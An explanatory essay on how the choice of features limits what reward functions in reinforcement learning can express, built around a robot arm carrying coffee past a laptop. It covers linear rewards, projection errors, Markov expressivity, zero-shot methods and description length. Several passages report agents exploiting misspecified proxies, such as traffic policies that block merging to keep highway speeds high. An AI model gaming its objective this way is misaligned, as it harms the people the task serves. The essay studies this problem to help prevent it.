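# How the choice of features shapes reward functions in reinforcement learning

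## What does it mean to define a reward over features?

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that brings more reward. The rule that assigns rewards to situations is the reward function, which someone has to write down or learn from data. It always works from some description of the situation, such as a camera image, the position of a gripper, or a classifier's output labelling the ground ahead as grass. The individual quantities in this description are called features, and a reward function cannot depend on anything the features don't capture.

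*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) lays out the standard model. A state, s, is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment, as the model represents it. In each state the agent takes an action chosen by a rule called a policy, π, which may be partly random. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and the agent's job is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many authors also multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

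A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls the process without its reward function a world model. A world model specifies what can happen but not what should happen.

The reward function has to define the whole task. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that the entire field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis goes further and holds that maximising expected cumulative reward captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming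 or refuting it.

Even when a suitable reward exists, it can be hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for driving well. They suggest that a driver maximises "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but hard to compute from the positions and speeds of cars.

### The cup and the laptop

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The owner of the cup and laptop wants the trip to be short, and wants the cup to stay low and not pass over the laptop.

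Several papers on robots that learn from people use versions of this task. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), an arm moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table near a laptop. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) includes a variant called Laptop Missing, in which the arm starts without a feature for the laptop. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) also uses laptop avoidance as a test case. In the simplest version, the arm's reward has two features, path length and height above the table, and none for the laptop.

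### From features to returns

A feature map, φ, takes a state and returns a list of k numbers. For the arm, φ(s) could be the distance the cup has just moved and its current height above the table, both in metres. The most common way to build a reward from such a list is a weighted sum:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The reward weights, w, set how much each feature counts. Both of the arm's weights are negative, because long paths and high cups are bad.

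To see how a whole policy fares, define its feature expectations, μ(π), as the expected total of each feature when the agent follows π, with the same discounting as the return. Abbeel and Ng's derivation then takes two lines:

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) | π] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) | π]

= w · E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π] = w·μ(π)

The first line substitutes the definition of the reward. The second moves w outside the expectation, which is valid because the weights are constants. A policy's expected return depends only on the k numbers in μ(π), however complicated the policy is.

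Suppose the trip takes ten steps, there is no discounting, and the cup stays 0.2 metres above the table throughout, high enough to clear the laptop. The straight route is 1.0 metre long and crosses the laptop, while a detour around it is 1.2 metres long. The feature totals are (1.0, 2.0) for the straight route and (1.2, 2.0) for the detour. With both weights at −1, the returns are −3.0 and −3.2, so the arm carries the coffee over the laptop. The straight route has the higher return for any choice of the two weights, as long as the weight on path length is negative. Suppose the reward also has a third feature, the number of steps spent above the laptop, with a weight of −1. If the straight route spends four steps there, its return falls to −7.0 while the detour's stays at −3.2, so the arm goes around.

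Exact ties are also possible. Suppose a lamp stands in the middle of the table, so the arm must swing left or right, and the two routes are mirror images except that one passes over the laptop and the other over bare wood. With only the two original features, both routes have the same μ, and therefore the same return under every choice of w. The agent's choice between them will depend on something like the random numbers that started its training.

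Similarly, if two policies have feature expectations within a distance ε of each other, and w has length at most 1, their returns differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng built a method of learning from demonstrations on this bound, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches it. The method finds a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's, so its return will be close to the expert's, and nobody has to discover the expert's weights. The guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that several policies can share the same feature counts. In the lamp example, a person could demonstrate the safe side every time, and the arm could match the path length and height perfectly while taking the other side.

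Some of this indifference comes from the weighted sum. A policy that carries the cup at 0.1 metres on half its trips and at 0.3 metres on the rest has the same expected height total as one that always carries it at 0.2, so no linear reward on height can distinguish them. A penalty on the square of the height would distinguish them, but a more flexible formula does not help with the laptop. If two trajectories have identical feature values at every step, any function of those features, including a neural network, gives them identical rewards. Bobu and colleagues stress in their 2022 paper that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, however powerful the function applied to them.

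### Where the features come from

The mathematics takes φ as given. In practice, a reward can use primitives (features it doesn't define further) from several different vocabularies. These vocabularies differ in who decides what a primitive means and when that meaning is fixed.

| Vocabulary | A possible primitive for the cup robot | Who defines it | When its meaning settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor values | A joint angle or a pixel | The hardware maker and the engineer who picks the sensors | When they build the robot |
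| Simulator variables | The exact position of a simulated cup | The simulator's programmers | When they write the simulator |
| Hand-coded predicates | "Gripper within 30 cm of the laptop" | The reward designer | When the designer writes the code, before training |
| Classifier outputs | The probability that the object below is a laptop | The people who label the examples, together with the training procedure | When the classifier's training ends |
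| Learned embeddings | One coordinate of a vector that a network computes from an image | Nobody directly; it falls out of the data and the training objective | When the network's training ends, or later if it keeps training alongside the reward |
| Written criteria | "Keeps liquids away from electronics" | The author of the sentence and whoever, or whatever, applies it | Partly at writing, partly at each judgement |

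The raw state in the top row already reflects human choices. In the 2022 cup experiments, it is a 27-dimensional list of positions for the arm's joints and the objects in the scene, along with the gripper's orientation. Someone had already chosen which objects to include, and the experimenters assumed that the robot had their positions, though they note that a vision system could supply them.

In a simulator, a reward can use quantities that no sensor would measure in the real world. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Their epidemic simulator models the true course of infection but shows the agent only test results. A designer can define the reward over true infections in the simulator, but would have only test results in a real city.

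Abbeel and Ng's driving features are typical predicates, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the features come from a classifier. An engineer named Alice trains a perception system to recognise terrain, then defines her reward over its outputs. Her formula may be short and readable, but the classifier's parameters determine what "grass" means in it.

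When a reward scores text from a language model, the basic feature is often a judgement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes developers building rewards from human annotations, AI labels or programmatic verifiers (programs that check an answer). A rater or another model must read and judge the text to turn a criterion such as "helpful" into a number, so two raters can derive different features from the same sentence.

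Designers can build features by hand or let a network learn them from observations. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) examined roughly this choice in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a review of more than 100 robotics papers. They concluded that more structured representations come closer to what people care about but always require more human effort. Learning directly from observations takes less design effort but needs more data, because a network with too few examples learns accidental correlations. This is a judgement about the literature, and nobody has measured how much extra data it takes to replace a given amount of design effort.

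### Intended rewards, proxy rewards and three errors

The intended reward is the function that would express what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy reward is the function the agent receives. Their values can differ, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proxy must preserve the intended reward's ranking of outcomes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls a reward misspecified when it fails to do so. A proxy can get the ranking wrong because of an incorrect weight, a missing feature, or a primitive that does not measure the quantity it is named for.

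Of these errors, wrong weights are the easiest to tolerate, up to a point. Suppose the intended weight on each of the straight route's four steps over the laptop is −1. If the designer writes −0.1 instead, a tenfold error, the arm still takes the detour. It switches to the straight route only when the penalty drops below 0.05 per step, because the 0.2 metres saved then outweigh the total penalty. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where a small error in the weights is enough to change the behaviour. Its proxy gives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone on the way to the real goal. An agent that stays at the stepping stone collects that reward indefinitely, while one that reaches the real goal gets a large reward but must then spend a very long time in another state, which lowers its average. The policy with the highest average reward therefore never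 leaves the stepping stone.

A missing feature differs from a wrong weight because there is no weight to correct. In Laptop Missing, the true weights are 0 for the cup's orientation, 10 for its distance from the table and 10 for the laptop. The arm starts with the orientation and table features, so it lacks one of the two features the person cares about and has one that is irrelevant.

A misnamed primitive is the hardest problem to catch by reading the reward, because the right word is there. Both cup papers have a laptop feature that could reasonably be called "distance from laptop", but the two features measure different things. The 2020 formula penalises the arm for being inside a sphere around the laptop. The 2022 formula ignores height and penalises any position within 0.3 metres horizontally. Under the 2020 formula, a cup held high enough to be outside the sphere incurs no penalty even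 when it is directly above the keyboard, where coffee could spill onto it.

A feature can also be reliable where the designer tested it and meaningless elsewhere. Alice trained her classifier on grass and dirt. When her robot meets lava, the classifier's output is arbitrary, so the reward is too, and the robot may drive in. The reward fails both because Alice had no feature for lava and because the features she did have are meaningless there.

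The closest published classification is Pan and colleagues' division into misweighting, ontological errors (the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept) and errors of scope (it measures only part of the relevant area). These categories do not exactly match the three errors above. For instance, they classify an epidemic reward that ignores political cost as ontological, though it looks like a missing feature. Their standard ontological example, however, is a misnamed primitive, in which average vehicle speed stands in for commute time. Larger policy networks learned to stop cars from merging onto the highway, which kept highway traffic moving fast but left passengers stuck on the ramp.

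Of their nine proxies, one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single error of scope led to policies with low true reward. Nine hand-built cases can't establish how often each kind of error does this in general. One of the misweightings counted as harmless, in the Atari game, also lowered the true reward once the agent trained for long enough.

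## Which goals can a given set of features express?

States with the same feature values must receive the same reward, a limit known as aliasing. Suppose the arm's only feature is l, which is 1 when the cup is over the laptop and 0 otherwise, but the owner minds only if the cup is full. If f is 1 for a full cup and 0 for an empty one, the intended reward at each step is −10·f·l. A reward based on l alone must give full and empty cups the same penalty over the laptop. If the two are equally common there, a penalty of 5 minimizes the average squared error, but the intended penalties are 10 for a full cup and 0 for an empty one.

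Adding f to the list ends the aliasing, because each of the four combinations of f and l now has its own feature values. Some function of the two features can therefore express the goal exactly, but a weighted sum still can't.

### The span of the features

In a world with N states, a reward function is a list of N numbers, so the possible rewards form an N-dimensional space. Rewards of the form w·φ fill only part of this space, called the span of the features, which has at most one dimension per feature. In the cup example, which has four states, the features 1, f and l (the constant 1 adds an offset) have a three-dimensional span, and the owner's goal lies outside it.

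The natural substitute is the closest reward inside the span. "Closest" usually means the smallest average squared error, E[(r − w·φ)²], where the average runs over some distribution of states. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives E[φ(r − w·φ)] = 0, and solving for the weights gives

w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹E[φr]

as long as no feature is a combination of the others. The fitted reward is the projection of r onto the span. The leftover part, r − w·φ, is the residual, and no choice of weights can recover any of it.

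For four equally likely states, the condition becomes three equations:

w₁ + ½w₂ + ½w₃ = −2.5

½w₁ + ½w₂ + ¼w₃ = −2.5

½w₁ + ¼w₂ + ½w₃ = −2.5

Their solution is the reward 2.5 − 5f − 5l.

| State | Intended reward | Best linear fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cup, away from the laptop | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Full cup, away from the laptop | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Empty cup, over the laptop | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
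| Full cup, over the laptop | −10 | −7.5 | −2.5 |

This fit is decent by ordinary statistical standards. It ranks the harmful state last and accounts for two thirds of the variance in the intended reward. It is a worse guide to behaviour. With a full cup, each step over the laptop lowers the reward by 5 more than a step clear of it, half of what the owner intended. The arm will therefore cross the laptop if, for example, the extra travel needed to avoid one such step would lower the reward by 7. With an empty cup, it will make unnecessary detours around the laptop. Because the fit penalises fullness everywhere, pouring out the coffee raises the reward by 5 per step wherever the arm is.

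The fit also depends on how often each state appears in the data. If the harmful state makes up 1% of the data and the other three share the rest equally, the same calculation gives it a reward of about −0.8. If it never appears, the best fit is zero everywhere, which has no error on the data. A fitted reward can therefore give a rare harmful state almost no penalty, even though the features include both fullness and position, which together define it.

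Adding the product f·l as a feature makes it possible to express the reward exactly, with a weight of −10 on the product and zero on every other feature.

### Goals that depend on what happened earlier

Adding features can't make every goal expressible, because the state may leave out something the goal depends on. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studied this limit for Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action, and possibly the next state, but not on earlier history. It allowed any such reward function, which is equivalent to having a separate feature for every possible step. If none of these functions can express a goal, no feature map on the same states can either.

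"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies from better to worse, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. For each kind of task, the paper proves that some environments contain tasks no Markov reward can express.

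One clear example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. Suppose the arm comes to two cups in turn and can deliver each one or leave it on the shelf, and the owner wants exactly one delivered. The return is the reward for the choice at the first cup plus the reward for the choice at the second. If "deliver, then leave" has the highest possible return, delivering must be a best choice at the first cup and leaving a best choice at the second. If "leave, then deliver" is also optimal, the opposite choices must be best too. Both choices are then equally good at each cup, so delivering both cups or neither is also optimal.

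Abel and colleagues call this set XOR-like, after the logical function "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The residuals in the table above have the same pattern, with one sign when f and l match and the other when they differ. In both cases, a sum of separate contributions can't represent a condition on the combination.

A reward function can express the cup task if the state at the second cup records what happened to the first. That one state then becomes two, so the reward can be 1 for leaving the second cup when the first is gone, and 1 for delivering it when the first is still on the shelf. Abel, Precup and colleagues' 2021 post of the same title gives a similar example, in which a robot must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was going, and its grid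 position doesn't record that.

Sometimes it is enough for a reward to rank the acceptable policies above the unacceptable ones, even if the acceptable ones are not all optimal. Suppose the owner will accept one delivery or none, but not two. Any reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal also makes the fourth, which makes both deliveries, optimal. A small penalty for each delivery ranks the three above the fourth, but it also introduces a preference for delivering nothing, which the owner never had. The linear fit has the same defect, since it ranks the worst state correctly by penalising harmless ones.

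If an environment is finite and known, a designer can check whether any reward expresses a task, defined as a set of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues compute how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and do the same for its neighbours, the policies that differ from it by a single action. A linear program then searches for a reward that gives the acceptable policies equal returns and every unacceptable neighbour a lower one. The procedure runs in polynomial time and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using it to identify when a representation of the state is insufficient for a task. Abel and colleagues also proved that even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

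To measure how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to contrived cases. But the result is little guide to how often the problem arises in practice, because few people want a random set of policies.

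Some of the failures also matter less than others. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, the agent must take a particular action in a state it never reaches. No reward can enforce this, because the action never affects the return. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* argues that policies with the same distribution of outcomes should count as equally preferred, and under that view the example is not a failure. This objection doesn't apply to the two-cup task, because delivering one cup and delivering two are different outcomes.

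Other formalisms have built-in memory. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far and changes the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs an ordering of policies that reward machines can express and Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "eventually reach the table and never touch the laptop", can express that ordering too. But in a deterministic environment, linear temporal logic can only divide deterministic policies into two classes, so it can't rank three of them as good, better and best.

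### Features chosen before the task

The span matters most when someone fixes the features before choosing the goal, as in zero-shot reinforcement learning. Because training an agent is slow, researchers try to do most of the work without a reward, then produce a good policy as soon as they have one. The most widely used zero-shot methods approximate each new reward using a fixed list of features.

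Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, describe the older approach. The successor features of a policy are its feature expectations counted from a given starting point:

ψ(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗφₜ | start in s, take action a, then follow π]

The expected return from that point, written Q(s, a), is ψ(s, a)·w, as derived in the previous section. An agent that has learned ψ for several policies can therefore evaluate each of them under a new reward by taking the dot product of its ψ with the new weights. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected return under any of the old policies.

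This works when the new reward is linear in φ. When it isn't, a bound that Reinke and Alameda-Pineda take from earlier work limits the shortfall in value to at most 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of three errors: the largest gap between the true reward and its linear substitute, the gap between the substitute and the nearest task the agent has already learned, and the error in learning ψ. In the cup example, the best linear reward leaves a first gap of 2.5. With γ = 0.9, that gap alone allows a shortfall of 50. Holding a full cup over the laptop forever incurs a total penalty of 100 under the intended reward, so the bound gives the owner little reassurance, though it describes only the worst case.

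A linear reward can be too limited even with a single feature. If an owner wants the cup near a particular height, the reward must peak there, but a linear reward on height can only favour greater or lesser heights. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda address this by predicting how often each feature value will occur, instead of each feature's expected total. Weighting the reward for each value by its predicted frequency and summing the results gives the expected return, so the reward can be any function of the features. Aliasing remains, because two states with the same features still receive the same reward.

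Successor features also need a person to supply φ. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, point out that if there is a separate task for reaching each state, φ needs one feature per state, and so infinitely many in a continuous space. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, give the same reason for moving to learned representations.

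Touati and Ollivier's alternative is the forward-backward representation. The agent explores without any reward and trains two networks, F and B. The forward network takes the current state and action, along with a list z of d numbers that selects a policy. The backward network takes a possible future state and action. Training adjusts them until F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) approximates how much discounted time the policy will spend at (s′, a′) after starting from (s, a), relative to how common that pair is in the training data. Since a return is just rewards weighted by the time spent collecting them, the rest follows quickly. When a reward r arrives, the agent computes

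z = E[r·B]

and chooses the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z. No further training is necessary. If the two networks fit perfectly, this policy is optimal for any bounded reward.

The agent keeps only the numbers in z from the new reward. Touati and Ollivier write, "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0." The network B acts as a learned feature map. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), the agent's value estimates are trained for the reward B·E[BBᵀ]⁻¹z. Substituting z = E[r·B] gives the least-squares fit of r on the features B, as in the cup calculation.

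There is still a reason to act on the projected reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that if the agent keeps only the linear summary, and the possible rewards are distributed like white noise, then the policy that is optimal for the projected reward is the best on average. White noise represents complete ignorance about the task, where the rewards of different states are unrelated. Human goals have far more structure, so the result justifies using the projection but doesn't show that the part of the reward it discards is unimportant.

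The information B loses depends on how it was trained, and it was trained to predict where the agent can go, with no information about what anyone values. Touati and Ollivier expected small representations to capture broad, long-range patterns first and to blur local detail. They saw this in a maze of four rooms, where an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal and had a blurrier value map than one with d = 75. For the cup robot, a penalty confined to the area above a laptop is this kind of local detail. Unless the coffee spills, a network that predicts movement also represents carrying it over a keyboard much like carrying it over bare wood.

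Performance improved with the number of dimensions. In the video game Ms. Pacman, where each state is a stack of four screen images, about 100 dimensions were enough for the agent to navigate, and the best-performing number matched a method trained specifically to reach goals. But the goals were 148 positions on the screen, so the test covered only navigation and left out most of what a person could ask for.

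A designer who knows roughly which variables future rewards will depend on can use less compute than raising d would require. Touati and Ollivier show that B can take only those variables as input, while F still receives the whole state. In Ms. Pacman, they gave B only the agent's two coordinates. The theoretical guarantee then covers any function of the chosen variables, linear or not, and the network doesn't use capacity on the rest of the screen. For the cup robot, the variables might be the cup's fullness and its position relative to the laptop. States that differ only in other ways become aliased, so the reward can't express an owner's later request to keep the arm away from a sleeping cat.

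### Recent work on the linear limit

Papers from 2026 differ on whether forward-backward methods are still limited to rewards in the linear span of their features. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) says that successor features are limited to the linear span of features designed in advance, and that the forward-backward approach removes both the linear restriction and the need to design features in advance. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* guarantees an optimal policy only for rewards in the linear span of the features. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) likewise starts from a reward that is linear in the backward representation B.

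Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. At that size, the backward features, B, can represent every reward. With fewer dimensions, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal values, and a more powerful network doesn't help. Continuous environments would need infinitely many dimensions. Every practical system has fewer dimensions than it needs, so learning the features changes which rewards they can express but still leaves some out.

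Zheng and colleagues' own method addresses a different problem. In the original algorithm, the policies depend on F while F is learning to predict them, which can keep training from settling. Their version learns about one fixed policy, then takes a single policy improvement step for whatever reward it is given. It scored 24% higher on average across ten simulated control domains. This gain comes from more stable training and leaves the dimension requirement unchanged. It suggests that unstable training had also been lowering scores on these benchmarks.

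Several other methods work around the limit. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* adapts the policy after the reward is given, to find a better one than the first projection selects. *TD-JEPA* (2025) notes that most zero-shot methods train policies for rewards that are linear in the features from a learned encoder. It trains a separate state encoder alongside that one. This may produce better features, but the policies are still trained for rewards that are weighted sums of those features.

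*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) also aims to go beyond "linear" problems, but there "linear" describes any objective that adds up over individual steps, whatever features it uses. The method handles objectives that don't add up this way, such as exploring widely. These objectives are closer to the two-cup problem than to the missing f·l.

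### An experiment with missing interactions

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) directly tests a reward model that lacks products of features. A "leader" sets the insulation and airflow of a simulated building with eight zones, and a "follower" controls the heating and cooling to maximise a reward the leader can't see. The leader fits a linear reward to the follower's observed behaviour and uses it to predict how the follower will react to new settings.

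In the mismatch test, the follower's true reward included products of the temperature deviations in two different zones. The leader's model had only the square of each zone's deviation (diagonal quadratic features), so it lacked these products. They have the same structure as f·l, the term that the linear cup reward could not express.

The leader performed about as well when the features did not match. Its average return was between −128.4 and −129.5, compared with −129.6 in the main experiment, where they matched. A leader that ignored the follower's reactions scored −153.2. The small differences mean little because each condition had only a few runs (five according to the text, three according to the figure caption) and the follower had a different reward in the mismatch test.

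However, the leader's return is weak evidence that the fitted reward was right, because a comparison method with access to the follower's exact reward did much worse, between −155.8 and −171.4. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to unstable gradients. They don't report the error in the estimated reward for this test. The experiment does show that a missing interaction can be harmless for a particular use. The linear cup reward is also harmless when the cup is always full and the detour is short, because the arm goes around the laptop anyway.

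### Why not use one feature per state?

If every state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere (one-hot features), the span of the features contains every reward on those states. Kusaka and colleagues note that one-hot features make misspecification harmless in discrete environments. The two-cup task still requires memory, because no reward on the existing states can express it.

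The drawback of one-hot features is that each state's weight has to be learned from that state's data alone. The matrix E[φφᵀ] has the probability of each state along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the least-squares formula splits into a separate calculation for each state. Each weight is the average reward observed in its state, and if a state never appears in the data, its weight can be anything.

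Suppose the table is divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and the state records the cup's cell and whether the cup is full. That makes 20,000 states, each with its own weight. If a person objects to coffee over one corner of the laptop, the arm learns nothing about the cell next to it. If the laptop can also sit in any cell, the number of states and weights rises to 200 million. The feature f·l needs only one weight, which stays correct wherever the laptop goes, provided that l can be computed.

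Kusaka and colleagues saw a mild form of this in a small discrete task. The reward they recovered correlated only weakly with the true one, mainly because of errors in regions with too few observed trajectories. The leader still did well because those regions had little effect on its decisions. Such errors would matter more to an owner whose main worry is a rare accident.

Adding every interaction produces as many features as one-hot encoding does. The features 1, f, l and f·l are four features for four states, and can express exactly what four one-hot features can. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a scene have 190 pairwise products and more than a million products in all, one for each possible combination of the facts. The single weight on f·l was enough because someone had already worked out which product mattered. Knowing which product to include makes it possible to state the goal and keeps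 the statement short, but a person may have to teach this to the agent.

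## Why does the same reward look simple in one vocabulary and complicated in another?

Once f·l is in the feature list, the cup owner's goal can be expressed with a single weight. If the features are camera pixels, expressing the same goal requires defining a cup, coffee, a laptop, and what it means for one thing to be above another. When two rewards fit the evidence equally well, designers and learning algorithms tend to choose the simpler one, so it matters whether a reward is simple because of the goal or because of the vocabulary.

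The standard measure is description length, the length of the shortest statement of something in a given language. In its most general version, Kolmogorov complexity, the language is a programming language and the statement is a program. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, treat a language U as a rule that turns a program p, a string of bits, into an output U(p). The complexity of an object x in that language is

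K_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

where |p| is the number of bits in p. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A typical record of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than the record itself. The object x can also be a reward function, as long as something finite represents it, such as a table of its values.

No program can compute K for every x. Bédard (2025) gives the standard proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. If such a program existed, a slightly longer one could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above a billion bits. But this longer program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string's complexity would be below a billion bits, contradicting how it was chosen. In practice, estimates of a reward's complexity are therefore upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has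 found.

### The cost of translation

Take two general-purpose languages, U and V. The invariance theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U, which exists because U is general-purpose. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x. The combined program's length is K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. If V is just U with some extra primitives, the interpreter is a dictionary that defines those primitives in U, and c is the length of those definitions.

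The choice of language can matter a lot for something as short as a reward function, although people often take the theorem to mean that it hardly matters. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff report that Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and that his example of an object with a practically definite complexity was the text of *War and Peace*. A novel that long takes millions of bits even after compression, so a few hundred make no difference, but a reward with two weights and two feature names might take only a hundred bits in all. *LT^2C^2* (2013) describes the constant as negligible for very long sequences but a fundamental problem for short ones.

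For rewards, the constant can also be far larger than Kolmogorov's estimate. Suppose V has a primitive for "laptop", and the only definition of it anyone can write in U is a small image classifier with a million parameters of 16 bits each. The dictionary takes about 16 million bits. The theorem still holds, but a reward that takes 100 bits in V could take up to about 16,000,100 in U.

A constant this size can change which of two rewards is simpler. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that if one string is simpler than another in some language, there is another general-purpose language that reverses the order. The second language has a long program built in and assigns it a very short code, so the complexity is "buried" in the machine, as they put it.

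Bédard's chain rule makes it possible to see where the buried bits went. For a feature vocabulary F and a reward r,

K(F, r) = K(F) + K(r | F*) + O(1)

Here F* is the shortest program for F, K(r | F*) is the length of the shortest program for r when F* is already available, and O(1) is an error bounded by a constant. A reward with one weight on f·l has a tiny K(r | F*). The definitions of "full" and "over the laptop" count toward K(F), the length of F*, so a designer who looks only at the reward formula doesn't see how long they are.

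### Eight sensors and their parities

The same effect occurs without classifiers. Suppose a shelf has eight sensors, x₁ to x₈, each equal to 1 when a cup stands on it and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 when an odd number of sensors equal 1.

The goal is met when an odd number of the eight sensors are on, which is true of 128 of the 256 possible settings. Written as a list of cases, the goal takes 128 conjunctions of the form "x₁ is on and x₂ is off and …", each including all eight sensors. No shorter list of this kind exists, because a conjunction that left out a sensor would be true whether that sensor was on or off, and flipping one sensor always turns an odd count into an even one. If the language has a symbol for parity, the same goal takes one symbol.

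The shelf can also be described with running parities, where pₖ is 1 when an odd number of the first k sensors are on. The goal is then just p₈. But a single sensor, such as the last one, now takes two features to express. It becomes x₈ = p₇ XOR p₈, because the last sensor is on exactly when counting it changes the parity.

| The reward is 1 when | Conjunctions needed with sensors | Conjunctions needed with running parities |
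|---|---|---|
| An odd number of all eight sensors are on | 128 | 1 |
| Sensor 8 is on | 1 | 2 |
| An odd number of sensors 2, 4, 6 and 8 are on | 8 | 128 |

The last row comes from replacing each even-numbered sensor with its pair of parities, which uses all eight of them.

Neither vocabulary is simpler in itself, because translating between them takes seven XORs in either direction. We can define the parities from the sensors with pₖ = pₖ₋₁ XOR xₖ, or the sensors from the parities with xₖ = pₖ₋₁ XOR pₖ. If the manufacturer had wired the shelf to report p₁ to p₈ instead, an engineer would have the same information, but she would have to define "sensor 8 is on" in terms of p₇ and p₈.

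No vocabulary gives every goal a short description. A yes-or-no goal for this shelf is a list of 256 answers, one per setting, so there are 2²⁵⁶ goals. Bédard's counting argument applies directly. There are fewer than 2²⁴⁶ programs shorter than 246 bits, so fewer than one goal in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the plain list. Changing the vocabulary changes which goals have these shorter programs, but it can't raise their number above this limit.

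### Grue and natural properties

Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman defined an object as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that those first examined after the date will be blue. "Grue" looks contrived to us because its definition mentions a date, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

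Among objects that are either green or blue, "grue" is "green" XOR "first examined after the date", and "green" is "grue" XOR "first examined after the date". The same problem arises with rewards. If a robot arm learns during 2026 that its owner dislikes coffee being carried over the laptop, its data fit equally well with a penalty for carrying coffee over the laptop until the end of the year and over bare wood from then on. A preference for short descriptions rules out this second reward only if the language has no primitive that changes value on that date.

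David Lewis replied in the 1980s that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things, so green is more natural than grue whatever words people use. In his account, the perfectly natural properties are roughly those of fundamental physics, and others are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. If Lewis is right, there is a privileged vocabulary, but it is inconvenient for writing rewards. "Laptop" and "spill" would need very long definitions in terms of mass and charge, and a penalty on an arbitrary region of space may have a shorter physical definition than a penalty on upsetting the owner.

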